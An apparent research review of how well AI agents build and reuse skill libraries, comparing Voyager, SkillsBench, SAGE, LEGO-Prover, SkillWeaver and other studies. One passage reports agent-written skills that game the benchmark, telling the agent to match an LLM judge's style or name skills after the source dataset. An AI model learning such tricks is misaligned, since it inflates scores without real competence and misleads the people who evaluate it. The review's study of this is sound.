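| Opus 4.7, law | 0.556 | 0.608 | 0.595 |
| Opus 4.7, finance | 0.414 | 0.398 | 0.442 |
| Opus 4.7, healthcare | 0.422 | 0.658 | 0.631 |
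| Average | 0.465 | 0.569 | 0.568 |

Keeping the history and feedback raised the average score by about 0.10, so the agents did learn from experience. Adding a skill library as well made no difference on average. Scores rose for three of the six pairs and fell for the other three.

The library did help on tasks with one short correct answer. Agents with a library did better than those with history alone in five of six comparisons and tied in the other. The published scores imply 40 such tasks in law, 11 in finance and 28 in healthcare. Across both models, agents would then have given 136 correct answers out of 158 with the library and 129 with history alone, so the advantage is consistent but totals seven answers. On tasks that a program checked, the library did at least as well in five of six comparisons, though some fields had very few of these tasks.

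On open-ended questions, where a language model graded the answers against a list of criteria, history alone did better in five of the six pairs. Guan and colleagues suggest that a written skill helps an agent follow a fixed procedure or output format, but can make the agent stick too closely to earlier solutions when a question has many good answers.

Another problem is that some of the published skills include advice about the benchmark. Opus 4.7 wrote a skill for medical advice that contains vaccination schedules for several countries, along with instructions to write the answer file early because some turns get cut off, save it under a particular path, and cover several aspects of the question because a language model may be grading it. GPT-5.3-Codex named a finance skill after the dataset that the questions came from and included advice to match the style the judge expects. Lessons like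 these raise the score without making the agent better at medicine or finance. An agent could learn the same lessons from its history, so some of the 0.10 gain may also come from getting used to the test.

How well an agent uses its library also depends on the model. GPT-4o, the oldest of the three, wrote 384 skills across the five fields, while GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 205 and used them more often. A separate model rated GPT-5.3-Codex's skills higher in every field. GPT-4o tended to write a new narrow skill for each task, while GPT-5.3-Codex combined several experiences into one skill, which is closer to consolidation.

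A library could matter more once the history is too long to fit in the model's input. A year of work would produce a much longer record than a hundred tasks, and the agent would have to summarise or search it. Guan and colleagues tested searching only with Opus 4.7 on healthcare. The agent scored 0.574 when it retrieved excerpts from its past runs, 0.631 with the library and 0.658 with its history alone. The library may therefore condense the record better than retrieved excerpts do, but one model in one field isn't much evidence.

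The same comparison is missing for Voyager. Removing its library also removed its only record of the programs it had written, so the ablation compared having a library to having almost no memory. Any record of earlier work, even a plain list of past programs and their results, might have produced some of the 1.6-fold speed-up.

### Training a model to write skills

The agents in these benchmarks got instructions to write skills, but no training in how to do it well. In *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), a different group from Voyager's, trained a model to write skills. Their method, SAGE, uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

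The SAGE agent works in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps that it operates by writing code. AppWorld's 750 tasks are grouped into 250 scenarios, each with three tasks that have similar instructions. The agent writes a function, calls it to do part of a task and saves it as a skill if it runs without an error. This is a weaker condition than Voyager's self-verification.

In training, the agent attempts two tasks from the same scenario, and the skills from the first are available in the second. The rewards for the two tasks are

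R₁ = r₁ + [r₁ = 1] · [r₂ = 1] · u

R₂ = r₂ + [r₂ = 1] · u

where r₁ and r₂ are the ordinary scores for the two tasks, between 0 and 1. Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, and u is 1 if the agent used a skill from the first task in the second. If it completes both tasks without reusing anything, each earns 1. If it completes both and reuses a skill, each earns 2. The first task therefore earns its bonus only if the skill goes on to be useful. Voyager had no such test of later usefulness.

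The model attempts each pair of tasks several times, and training favours the attempts that scored above the group's average. This procedure is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Wang, Yan and colleagues also used it to train a baseline without a skill library. They built the baseline themselves because the developers of the closest earlier method had not released their code or model. Both versions use Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model from 2024.

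| AppWorld's standard test set | GRPO without a library | SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 69.2% | 72.0% |
| Scenarios with all three tasks completed | 51.8% | 60.7% |
| Average steps per task | 16.4 | 12.1 |
| Average tokens written per task | 3,613 | 1,475 |

The paper's main result, 8.9% higher scenario completion, is a rise in percentage points, from 51.8% to 60.7%. The share of individual tasks completed rose by only 2.8 points. One likely reason scenario completion rose more is that an agent using the same function for all three tasks in a scenario tends to pass or fail them together. More scenarios are then completed even when the total number of completed tasks hardly changes. This consistency is still useful to someone who relies on an agent for a recurring job.

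The savings are easier to interpret. SAGE took 26% fewer steps and wrote 59% fewer tokens, because calling a stored function takes much less text than writing it again. Voyager's library also mostly saved effort.

Training was necessary for this result. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could not follow the instructions for writing and using skills well enough from even a carefully designed prompt. Wang, Yan and colleagues had to train the model on successful examples from more advanced models before reinforcement learning could work. The trained agent completed more than three times as many scenarios as agents that relied on prompting. SAGE is therefore evidence for combining a library with a model trained to use it, and a company that only adds a skills folder to an existing agent probably won't see the same gains.

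The test conditions were also favourable. Each scenario offers three similar tasks, which is close to the best case for reuse. In the main evaluation, the agent automatically received the skills from the right scenario, so it did not have to find them in a large collection. AppWorld also resembles a game in that its apps have documented interfaces that the agent calls from code, and a program checks whether each task succeeded.

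### How close these tests come to actual use

None of these five experiments measured agents in actual use. SkillsBench has the closest tasks, since they come from professional work, but it starts every run in a fresh container and never carries a self-generated skill over to a different task. ContinualSkillBench does carry skills over, but it takes its tasks from existing benchmarks, arranges them so that skills can transfer, and gives the agent a score and detailed feedback after each one. In actual use, an agent may get no feedback to learn from, because a user who receives a poor report may just rewrite it and say nothing.

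A direct test would give two copies of an agent the same stream of real requests for several months. One copy would write and maintain skills, while the other would keep only its history and its users' corrections. Researchers would then measure how much of each copy's work people had to redo and how much time they spent checking it. The second copy is essential because in ContinualSkillBench, almost all of the gain that the agent with a skill library showed over an agent with no memory came from keeping the history.

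## Does a larger library get used?

Each skill stored in a library is supposed to make later tasks easier. For that to happen, the agent has to find a stored skill, recognise that it applies and use it again. A higher success rate doesn't prove that the agent did this, because the software that builds a library often also gives the model more attempts, more feedback and more computation.

### Counting reuse in two mathematical systems

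LEGO-Prover turns proofs written in ordinary language into formal proofs that the program Isabelle can check. Its prover attempts the problems, while its evolver writes lemmas (small proved statements that can help prove larger ones) and stores them for the prover to retrieve. TroVE answers mathematical word problems by writing Python programs, and saves helper functions for later questions. Both papers reported gains in accuracy and described their systems as learning reusable tools.

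Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, checked whether the tools were reused. For LEGO-Prover they used the published logs, which contain the final, successful attempt at each solved problem. They didn't count a lemma's first use, so a lemma that appeared in three solutions counted as reused twice. They searched for each lemma's exact text, then for its name alone, in case the model had reworded the lemma.

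LEGO-Prover learned more than 20,000 lemmas over four test runs. Only 1,233 of them, about 6%, were given to the prover in a successful attempt. One lemma appeared word for word in two solutions. Six lemma names appeared in two solutions, and none appeared in three.

TroVE's designers had not released logs, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran it on 3,201 test questions. Its libraries ended up with 15 functions. TroVE reused only two of them in correct answers: a perfect-square check once and a prime-number check twice. A model can write either function from scratch in a few lines.

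### Where the gains came from

If the lemmas weren't being reused, something else must have raised LEGO-Prover's scores. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspected self-correction, because the system puts failed lemmas on a list and the evolver tries them again. They gave each problem its own library, so that nothing could pass between problems, and the system solved only one problem fewer. But this test used 12 problems, which gave the normal version little chance to reuse anything either.

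Their test of TroVE is more convincing. TroVE writes 15 programs for each question and takes the most common answer. Five use the library, five create a new helper function and five do neither. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues replaced the five library attempts with more of the other two kinds, keeping the total at 15. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested, and the rise was statistically significant in two. In number theory, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. Most of TroVE's benefit therefore seems to come from voting among many attempts.

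A stored lemma could still help as an example to imitate, even if the prover never copies it. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), a follow-up on LEGO-Prover, measured how much of a lemma's text would have to be deleted or replaced to match part of a solution. Lemmas that the prover had retrieved resembled at least one solution more closely than lemmas it had not retrieved, so it was borrowing from them. But the lemmas were too specific to help with a second problem, since retrieved lemmas were no more likely than the others to resemble two solutions. With GPT-4o-mini, 13 of 189 successful proofs contained a retrieved lemma word for word, and no lemma appeared word for word in two proofs.

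The follow-up also compared costs. On a fifth of the test set, with the same number of attempts for each method, GPT-4o solved 29.3% of problems with LEGO-Prover and 23.1% with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method with no library. However, each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much, partly because the evolver ran alongside the prover. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues cut LEGO-Prover's attempts to match the simpler method's budget, its score fell to 23.8%, and the remaining difference is within the noise. With GPT-4o-mini, the simpler method solved more problems even when both had the same number of attempts.

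### The same test for game agents

Game papers have the same problem, since they mostly report scores. The runs compared in Voyager had the same number of rounds, but rounds count only the requests for code, not the calls that chose tasks, judged success and described new skills. Voyager therefore probably used more computation per round than AutoGPT. The problem is smaller when comparing Voyager with and without its library, because the two versions differed only in the computation needed to run the library.

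Wang and colleagues also did not report how often later programs called each stored program. Their retrieval test showed that GPT-4 nearly always received the right program, but not whether it used that program. Some reuse clearly happened, since some of the published programs call others. A count of these calls would show whether reuse was spread across most of the library or limited almost entirely to a handful of basic programs.

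Minecraft should produce more reuse than mathematics does, because its recipes depend on one another. An agent that makes several iron tools, for example, has to smelt iron repeatedly. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the questions given to TroVE were too varied for much reuse, and that standard Python libraries already covered what they had in common. The mathematical results are therefore weak evidence about how much Voyager reused its skills, but they are strong evidence that reuse can't be inferred from accuracy. Outside mathematics, DynaSaur, an agent that writes its own functions for general assistant tasks, had leading results on its benchmark even though its developers reported little direct reuse.

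### How many skills can a model choose from?

As a skill library grows, it can become harder for an agent to pick out the useful skills. The results of two experiments appear to conflict on how large a library must be before this matters.

Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a request and a list of up to 200 invented skills, and asked for the identifier of the right one. Both models scored above 90% with up to 20 skills and about 20% with 200. Li fitted the results with the curve

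accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ)

where N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a small library, κ is the size at which accuracy falls to half of α, and γ sets how steep the fall is. The estimate of κ was about 92 skills for GPT-4o-mini and 84 for GPT-4o. Li describes the fall as a sudden transition, but the fitted curve passes through roughly 70% at 50 skills and 45% at 100, which is closer to a steady decline.

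*SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in Claude Code with real skills from public repositories. Each library had one skill that fitted the task, plus 0, 9, 19 or 29 others chosen at random. Performance dropped when the library grew from one skill to ten, especially for the weaker models, and then changed little up to 30. When agents failed with the larger libraries, they had usually called no skill. They called a wrong skill in at most a few percent of runs, mostly one with a broad description, such as `test-driven-development`.

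The two experiments measured different decisions. Li's models had to name a skill, so they could choose the wrong one but could not ignore the library. Han and colleagues gave their agents a task, which an agent could start without opening any skills. An agent that never looks for a skill will miss the right one whether the library holds ten skills or thirty, which would explain why the curve flattens.

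The larger libraries also contained more similar skills. Li drew each library from a pool of 200 skills in 40 categories of five. A library of 20 contains few skills from the same category, while the library of 200 contains all five from every category. A model that always found the right category and then guessed among the skills in it would score about 83% with 20 skills, 39% with 100 and 20% with 200. Li's fitted curve for GPT-4o-mini gives about 90%, 45% and 20%. So most of the decline could come from confusion between similar skills, with little effect from the length of the list itself.

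Li's follow-up experiment is consistent with this. With 20 clearly distinct skills, both models chose correctly every time. When the 20 consisted of ten skills and ten similar competitors, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percentage points.

Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCoach*, help to connect the two results, because they used real skills, recent models and far larger libraries. Their models could list, search and read skills before choosing some or none, but didn't have to carry out the task. Zhu and colleagues scored each choice as

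F1 = 2 × (correct skills chosen) / (skills chosen + skills needed)

which penalises both missing skills and unnecessary ones. They then looked for the library size at which the score fell by at least 0.10 and did not recover. That happened at about 26 added skills for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 45 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 55 for GPT-5.5 and 194 for Opus 4.7. With 50,000 added skills, GPT-5.5 found none of the right ones in 60% of cases and Opus 4.7 in 40%. These rates are all multiples of 10%, which suggests a small set of test cases, so the exact thresholds mean little. The ordering of the models is more believable, as is the general finding that recent models cope with many more skills than GPT-4o did.

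Similarity lowered scores in this experiment too. With 50 skills added in each case, GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 when they were unrelated to the task and 0.59 when they closely resembled the right skill. Opus 4.7 fell from 0.87 to 0.71.

This is a problem for libraries that agents write for themselves, because an agent that does the same kind of work every day will tend to store many versions of the same procedure. A weak model may make this worse, as GPT-4o did in ContinualSkillBench. A library of 50 skills for writing one company's reports, each with slightly different rules, could be harder to use than a library of several hundred unrelated skills.

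### From hand-picked skills to a pool of 34,000

These experiments measured whether agents chose the right skill, but most did not measure how a bad choice affected the finished work. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), a different group from Odyssey's, measured that effect in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*. They took 84 tasks from SkillsBench and made the skills progressively harder to use. They also collected 34,198 public skills for the agents to search.

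In the easiest setting, Liu and colleagues gave the agent the curated skills for its task and told it to load them all. In the next, the agent chose which to load. Then they added irrelevant skills, bringing the total to five. In the last two settings, the agent had to search the whole pool, first with the curated skills included and then without them. The table shows the share of runs that passed.

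| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| Curated, agent told to load all of them | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| Curated, agent decides | 51.2% | 31.6% |
| Curated plus irrelevant skills | 43.5% | 33.7% |
| Agent searches the pool, curated skills included | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Agent searches the pool, curated skills removed | 38.4% | 19.7% |
| None | 35.4% | 20.5% |

Skills raised Opus 4.6's pass rate by 20 points under the easiest condition and by 3 points under the hardest. Of that 17-point drop, 12 points were lost before the agent had to search for skills. When it could decide for itself what to load, it loaded all the curated skills in only 49% of runs, and in 31% when irrelevant skills were mixed in. The agent missed much of the benefit even with five skills available. Han and colleagues found the same kind of failure in their larger libraries.

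Loading skills does not guarantee better results either. A third model, Kimi K2.5, loaded at least one skill in 86% of runs when it could choose, compared with 62% for Opus 4.6. But telling Kimi K2.5 to load everything barely changed its pass rate, which was 38.5% with the instruction and 38.9% without it.

The bottom two rows best match the situation of someone who installs public skills and hopes that one will fit. Opus 4.6 did slightly better than with no skills, while Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 did slightly worse. With three runs per task, gaps of one to three points could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that public skills are harmful. On these tasks, though, most of the skills' value depended on having one written for the task. SkillsBench may exaggerate this dependence, because some of its curated skills are close to solution guides. For a task about counting flood days,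 they supply the data source, the web address for the flood thresholds and code for the count.

Searching the same pool raised Opus 4.6's score from 57.7% to 61.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks not designed around skills. Kimi K2.5 gained a similar amount, and Qwen3.5 gained nothing.

### Remedies

Better search helps a little, but even the best method Liu and colleagues tested missed about a third of the relevant skills. They first used the task description as a single query and compared its embedding with those of the skills' names and descriptions, much as Voyager's search does. The top five results contained 47% of the curated skills. That rose to 63% when Opus 4.6 could write its own queries, inspect the results and search again, while the same procedure with keyword search alone found only 27%. Combining both kinds of search and indexing the full text of each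 skill brought the figure to 65.5%, with the full text adding just two points. Voyager's simpler search rarely missed, but it covered a far smaller library in which one model had written all the descriptions.

Li tried sorting the library into groups, so that the model chose a group first and then a skill within it. In libraries of 60 to 120 skills, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to 84%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. But the groups contained near-synonyms such as "Calculate Sum", "Compute Total" and "Sum Numbers", only one of which counted as correct. In a working library, choosing one of the others might do no harm, and merging them all would be simpler than adding a second selection step.

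Since many agents never open the right skill, Han and colleagues tried putting its full text in the model's input from the start. Agents that had often overlooked skills used them much more, though they followed the instructions no more closely than when they had opened the file themselves. This approach scales poorly, because public skills have a median length of about 1,200 tokens, so 30 of them would take up about 36,000 tokens before any work began. The benefit was largest for skills with obscure names, such as `moltbook-validator` and `tdd`, and small for those whose names contained obvious keywords. Clearer names might therefore have some of the same effect without the extra tokens, but they did not test renaming.

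The most effective remedy in Liu and colleagues' study was also the most expensive. Without seeing the benchmark's tests, the agent attempted the task with the skills it had found, judged what had worked, and wrote a new set of skills for a second attempt. When the curated skills were in the pool, this raised Opus 4.6's score from 40.1% to 48.2% but lowered Kimi K2.5's from 33.5% to 26.7%. Without the curated skills, Opus 4.6 gained nothing and the other two models gained only two or three points, so rewriting mostly made good skills easier to use.

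On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the same procedure raised Opus 4.6's score from 61.4% to 65.5%. The objection that Berlot-Attwell and colleagues raised against LEGO-Prover also applies to these gains. The agent had already worked through the task once before its scored attempt, and Liu and colleagues did not compare it with an agent that made the same extra attempt without skills. Rewriting skills without a particular task in mind, which an owner could do once for the whole library, added at most about two points for Opus 4.6.

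### What the owner of a library should record

The number of skills in a library is a poor measure of its value. A useful log would record, for every task, which skills the harness offered, which the agent opened, which it followed or ran, and whether the work passed. Each step can fail separately and needs a different fix. If the harness never offers a skill, the problem is in the search. If the agent sees a skill and doesn't open it, the name or description probably needs work. If the agent opens it and the task still fails, the instructions need review.

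Each skill should also carry a record of the task that produced it, so that the owner can leave out the first use when counting reuse, as Berlot-Attwell and colleagues did. The owner can then measure reuse with two figures: the share of skills that have helped with at least one later task, and the share of tasks that used a skill from an earlier one. Skills that nobody has opened for months are the obvious ones to prune.

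To find skills an agent should have opened but didn't, a person has to sample tasks done without any skill and check whether the library contained one that applied, because a log only lists the skills that were opened. The owner needs to repeat this check after changing the harness, because the same model can open relevant skills at a different rate in a different harness. Han and colleagues found that Kimi K2.6 opened the relevant skill in 34% of runs in Claude Code and 71% in Codex, while Opus 4.7 opened it in 97% of runs in Claude Code and 84% in Codex.

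But more use is not always better. Han and colleagues took 779 runs in which an agent had opened the right skill and compared each with a run of the same model on the same task without a library. Agents that followed the skill closely completed more of the task than they did without the library. Those that scored below about 0.5 out of 1 for following its steps and prohibitions completed less, often because they adopted the skill's tools or format without carrying out the full procedure. The models that used skills best also tended to open skills that didn't apply.

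Costs belong in the log too. A skill saves resources overall only if

n × s > c + m × d

where n is the number of later tasks that use it, s is the average saving each time, c is the cost of writing and testing it, m is the number of sessions that include its description, and d is the cost of including it. Suppose a skill takes 50,000 tokens to write and saves 2,000 per use. It needs 25 later uses to break even, before counting the sessions in which its description took up space for nothing.

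Of these quantities, s is the hardest to measure, because tasks that use a skill may be easier than the rest. The owner can estimate it by switching off the library for a small random share of tasks while letting the agent keep its history and the same budget.

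## Who chooses the tasks when there is no game to explore?

An agent reuses a skill only when a later task needs it, so the value of a skill library depends on which tasks the agent practised while building it. Voyager chose its practice tasks through an automatic curriculum, and replacing that curriculum hurt performance more than any other change for which Wang and colleagues gave a figure. A deployed agent gets most of its tasks from users, but between requests it could practise on tasks it sets itself. Researchers have tried this on websites, in software repositories and with large sets of software tools.

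### Why a curriculum works in Minecraft

Minecraft's recipes build on one another. Mining a diamond takes an iron pickaxe, which takes iron ingots, which take raw iron and a furnace, and so on back to a log. A player's inventory therefore shows roughly which steps are within reach. GPT-4 had already learned a lot about the game in training, and the curriculum prompt included what the agent was carrying and which tasks had proved too hard.

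Wang and colleagues also added details to the prompt gradually. At first it included only the agent's equipment, position, nearby blocks and ten basic kinds of inventory item. They added nearby creatures after five completed tasks and the full inventory after seven. After fifteen, GPT-3.5 also wrote and answered questions about the agent's situation, such as what to do after making a wooden pickaxe, with the option of using a Minecraft wiki.

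The goal in the prompt also suited the game. GPT-4 was supposed to discover as many diverse things as possible, and the experiment counted distinct items, so any new item was progress even if nobody had a use for it. GPT-4 sometimes proposed items that did not exist in Minecraft at the time, such as a copper sword, but each such mistake used up at most four of the agent's 160 rounds.

### What the 93% drop compares

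For the random curriculum, Wang and colleagues listed 101 items that Voyager had obtained and drew each task from the list at random, ignoring prerequisites. An early task could be to make a compass. In the new-world test, Voyager without its library needed 26 rounds on average to make one from an empty inventory, even with GPT-4 splitting the task into subgoals. An agent that abandons each task after four rounds would almost always fail at it, and 40 such failures use up a whole run. The random curriculum reduced the number of items obtained by 93%, which would leave four or five of the original 63.

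So task order matters a great deal in Minecraft. But a random order is a very weak baseline, and beating it does not show that a model has to choose the order.

Wang and colleagues tested one task order written by people. It had ten steps: mine three logs, craft a crafting table, craft a wooden pickaxe, mine eleven cobblestone, craft a stone pickaxe, craft a furnace, mine three iron ore, smelt the ore, craft an iron pickaxe and mine a diamond. They report that it fell short of the automatic curriculum, and show the result only in a chart. The list was a reasonable plan for getting a diamond, but it was almost bound to score lower because the score was the number of kinds of item an agent obtained, and completing all ten steps gives only about a dozen.

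A fairer comparison would have used the same 101 items, ordered so that ingredients came before the items made from them, and let the agent skip whatever it already had. The automatic curriculum might still have done better, because it can adapt to the agent's surroundings. In Wang and colleagues' example, an agent that starts in a desert should collect sand and cactus before iron. That is a real advantage over a fixed list, but neither of their comparisons measures it.

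For deployed agents, the new-world test is more informative than the 93% figure. In that test, the experimenters set the four goals, so Voyager's self-chosen practice could help only through the library it had already filled. When someone else sets the tasks, the only measured benefit of that practice is the library's speed-up of about 1.6 times.

### Practising on a website

*SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest equivalent to Voyager outside games. Its web agent explores a site before anyone gives it work there. GPT-4o receives a screenshot of the page, its address and an outline of its buttons and text fields, then proposes a skill that the library doesn't have yet. The skill can be to follow a procedure (identify a pill from its imprint and colour), navigate to a place on the site (the customer reviews) or collect information (every commit in a code repository).

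The agent then attempts the task, and a language model judges whether it succeeded. If it did, GPT-4o turns the recorded actions into a Python function, which the system tests and debugs with sample inputs. Each site gets 160 iterations, each spent either attempting a proposed skill or testing an existing one.

Only the prompt controls difficulty. It specifies short tasks that a single function can complete, and a progression from simple skills to combinations of them. After some exploration, the agent started to write functions that called earlier ones, including one that closes a pop-up and then applies two search filters.

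Zheng and colleagues tested the libraries on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on self-hosted imitations of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site, a content manager and a map. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 22.6% to 29.8%. The smaller GPT-4o-mini, using the functions GPT-4o had written, went from 9.2% to 14.1%. On four live websites, the rate rose from 40.2% to 56.2%. The live test had only 57 tasks, so the gain was about nine tasks, five of them on a site about medicines. On the car site, the functions often brought the agent close to the goal, but it failed at the last steps and its score did not change.

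These gains are good evidence that self-chosen practice can be useful, because the agent did not pick the test tasks. People wrote the tasks for the live sites, and the agent's practice still helped with them. But the agent used 800 practice iterations, 160 on each of five sites, to solve roughly 58 more WebArena tasks. A skill library is worth that much practice only if people keep using the same sites.

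The experiment does not show that the agent chose its practice tasks well, because it had no comparison agent that practised just as much on tasks from another source, such as a site's help pages or a list of common requests. Zheng and colleagues instead compared the agent's functions with official interfaces written by people. The functions did about as well as the official interfaces on the forum and the shop, where those interfaces are limited, and worse on the code-hosting site and the map, where they are extensive. The main results compare the agent only before and after exploration, so they don't show whether the benefit had levelled off long before the 160th iteration.

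### Planting bugs in order to repair them

In software, a model can make its own practice tasks by breaking working code. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code World Model in two roles. The model starts with a container that holds a code repository and the software needed to run it. In the first role, it works out how to run the tests, plants a bug and weakens the tests so they no longer catch it. In the second, it sees the tests it removed in the first role and has to make the code pass them again.

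This experiment updates the model's weights and stores no skills, so it is evidence about whether a model can learn from tasks it sets itself, and only indirectly about skill libraries.

A program checks each bug before the second role sees it. Enough tests must pass on the original code, some of them must fail once the bug is in, and every changed file must contribute to a failure. The reward for planting a bug then depends on s, the share of repair attempts that fix it completely:

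r = −1 if the bug fails the checks

r = −0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1

r = 1 − 1.8s if 0 < s < 1

The reward formula favours bugs that are very hard but not impossible to repair. The reward is 0.775 when one attempt in eight repairs the bug, 0.1 when half do, and negative when more than about 56% do. The broken code from a failed attempt can also become a new bug, which is closer to the mistakes programmers make.

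The trained model scored 10.4 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and 7.8 points higher on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it also outperformed a model trained in the same repositories on issues and tests that people had written or curated. This is surprising because both benchmarks include problem descriptions in ordinary language, which the self-play tasks never did. Part of the advantage may come from having more tasks, since a model can plant many bugs in a repository that came with only a few usable issues.

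The ablations suggest that matching difficulty to the learner mattered little. Wei and colleagues replaced the reward above with one based only on whether the bug was valid, and the model did almost as well. They suspect that a single noisy success rate gives little information about what made a bug hard. They add that bugs of the wrong difficulty slow training but don't harm it.

A failed task has different consequences in this experiment than in Voyager's, which may be why their results look opposite. Voyager carries its inventory from one task to the next, so if it fails to get iron, it can't make anything that requires iron. In bug repair, every task begins with a complete repository, so an impossible bug wastes only the computation spent on it. Most office tasks are more like bug repair, because a user supplies the files. The inventory probably accounts for much of the very large effect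 of task order in Minecraft, so the effect would probably be smaller in settings like these.

The instructions for planting bugs mattered more than the difficulty reward. When the prompt only asked for a bug, the model tended to make one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and it learned the least from these. It learned more when the prompt told it to delete large pieces of code while keeping the project runnable. It learned the most when some prompts also told it to undo changes from the project's history. So people still designed much of this curriculum by writing the prompts and choosing the repositories.

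Wei and colleagues also tried training the model only to repair a fixed collection of bugs from earlier self-play, which worked less well than letting it keep making new ones. They credit the changing supply of tasks, but the full version also learned from planting bugs, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. Performance with the full method rose steadily during training, with no sign of the decline that self-teaching might cause.

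Other systems have a model set problems without a repository. Wei and colleagues describe two from 2025. In Absolute Zero, from which they adapted their reward, one model both proposes and solves coding tasks. R-Zero trains a challenger and a solver together. Wei and colleagues accept that such training improves reasoning, but argue that it can't teach a model anything beyond the rules of its environment and what it already knows. They point out that a person alone with a Python interpreter could learn every detail of Python and still know nothing about how large projects work. If they are right, a self-set task is worth more when the environment contains something to discover, as Minecraft and a company's codebase do.

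*SWE-growth* (2026) ties the bugs more closely to the learner's weaknesses by building new ones from tasks that the model failed in the previous round. A frozen teacher model attempts the same tasks with a matching budget, which can help distinguish a hard bug from an impossible one when the learner's success rate is zero. Because the method starts from real issues that developers have already fixed, it gives up some of the independence from human data that Wei and colleagues wanted.

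### Does it help to practise what the agent has not covered?

An agent could also look for gaps in its experience and practise there. *SkillX* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from a different group than Voyager, tests this with GLM-4.6, an open-weight model. The agent first attempts a set of training tasks and writes skills from its successes. It then explores, concentrating on tools it has never called or that often fail, and the system turns what the agent finds into new practice tasks. The skills are text, and the model's weights stay fixed.

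They ran three rounds of skill writing and revision, with and without this exploration, on two benchmarks. AppWorld is the simulated set of apps on which SAGE was trained, and BFCL-v3 tests calls to software functions over several turns. The table gives success rates averaged over four runs. Without any skills, GLM-4.6 scored 60.27% on AppWorld and 76.67% on BFCL-v3.

| Round | AppWorld, no exploration | AppWorld, guided exploration | BFCL-v3, no exploration | BFCL-v3, guided exploration |
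|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.35% | 64.58% | 78.50% | 78.50% |
| 2 | 64.29% | 64.88% | 79.50% | 78.83% |
| 3 | 61.46% | 64.88% | 78.83% | 78.83% |

Exploration raised scores by as much as 3.4 points on AppWorld but not at all on BFCL-v3. The 3.4-point gain overstates the benefit, because it comes from the third round, when the version without exploration got worse. Wang, Yu and colleagues attribute that decline to overfitting, which happens when an agent keeps rewriting its skills to suit the same few training tasks. If each version stops at its best round, exploration raises the score by 0.6 points on AppWorld and lowers it by 0.7 on BFCL-v3.

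Someone still has to decide when to stop. Wang, Yu and colleagues describe stopping when the score on the test tasks no longer improves, but the owner of a deployed agent has no such score. With exploration, the AppWorld result held steady in the third round instead of dropping by almost three points. New practice tasks may therefore protect a library from too much revision, though one sequence of three rounds is thin evidence. They also report that guided exploration produced more new skills than random exploration, which kept rediscovering old ones. This is a reason to aim practice at gaps in the library, provided that later tasks use the extra skills.

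*Evolve Where It Matters* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "coverage" differently, to decide which part of a skill to revise rather than which task to practise. After a failed run, a language model labels each instruction in the skill as followed, not followed, or not covered because the situation never came up. In the paper's example, an agent adds up a list of orders. It ignores an instruction to give the total in US dollars because every order is in euros, and the instruction about refunds doesn't apply because no order was refunded. The agent that revises the skill uses the labels to make the dollar instruction clearer, where it might otherwise have rewritten instructions that were fine.

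On the 87 SkillsBench tasks, GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 39 with no skill and 35 with a skill it had written in advance, which fits the earlier finding that untested skills don't help. With up to five rounds of revision, it passed 59. This supports the view that self-generated skills need repair, but each revision also gave the agent another attempt at the task. When Tan and colleagues ran the agent five more times with the unrevised skills, it passed 48 tasks at least once, so over half of the 24-task gain could have come from extra attempts.

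Of the 52 tasks that the original skills had failed, the full method recovered 24, and the same method without labels recovered 19. The labelled version recovered seven tasks that the unlabelled version missed, and the unlabelled version recovered two that the labelled version missed. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven nearly one time in five. In three more runs of the final skills, the labelled version led by an average of five tasks per run, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 9.7. The labels probably help, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

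In this experiment, the agent revised each skill on one task and was then scored on that same task by a test program that checked whether it had passed. The result therefore applies to recurring jobs and provides little evidence about new ones. The "not covered" label could still guide practice. If no order has included a refund, nobody knows whether the refund instruction works, so the owner could add a refunded order to a test file and run the skill on it. Tan and colleagues did not use the labels this way.

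### When the tasks come from users

Wang and colleagues tried one arrangement that looks more like ordinary use. People took over the curriculum's role and broke two building projects, a house and a Nether portal (a gateway to another part of the game), into steps for the agent. The demonstration had no comparison, but it shows how the roles change when somebody wants a particular result. The person supplies the goal and some of the order, and the agent works out each step.

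Novelty is a poor guide to what a user will want next. An agent on a shop's website could learn to use every search filter while the owner needs the same sales report each Monday. A record of past requests gives at least a rough estimate of how often later tasks will use a skill, which a prompt asking for something new does not. The record also gives the agent a starting point for practice, much as the training tasks did in *SkillX*. ContinualSkillBench orders its tasks from easy to hard, but users won't order their requests that way, so the agent might practise easier versions of a request it has failed.

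An agent that relies only on past requests would also be unprepared for anything unfamiliar. The results on live websites suggest that some exploration in advance helps, at least with GPT-4o, which failed most tasks on these sites without it. A stronger model may need less preparation.

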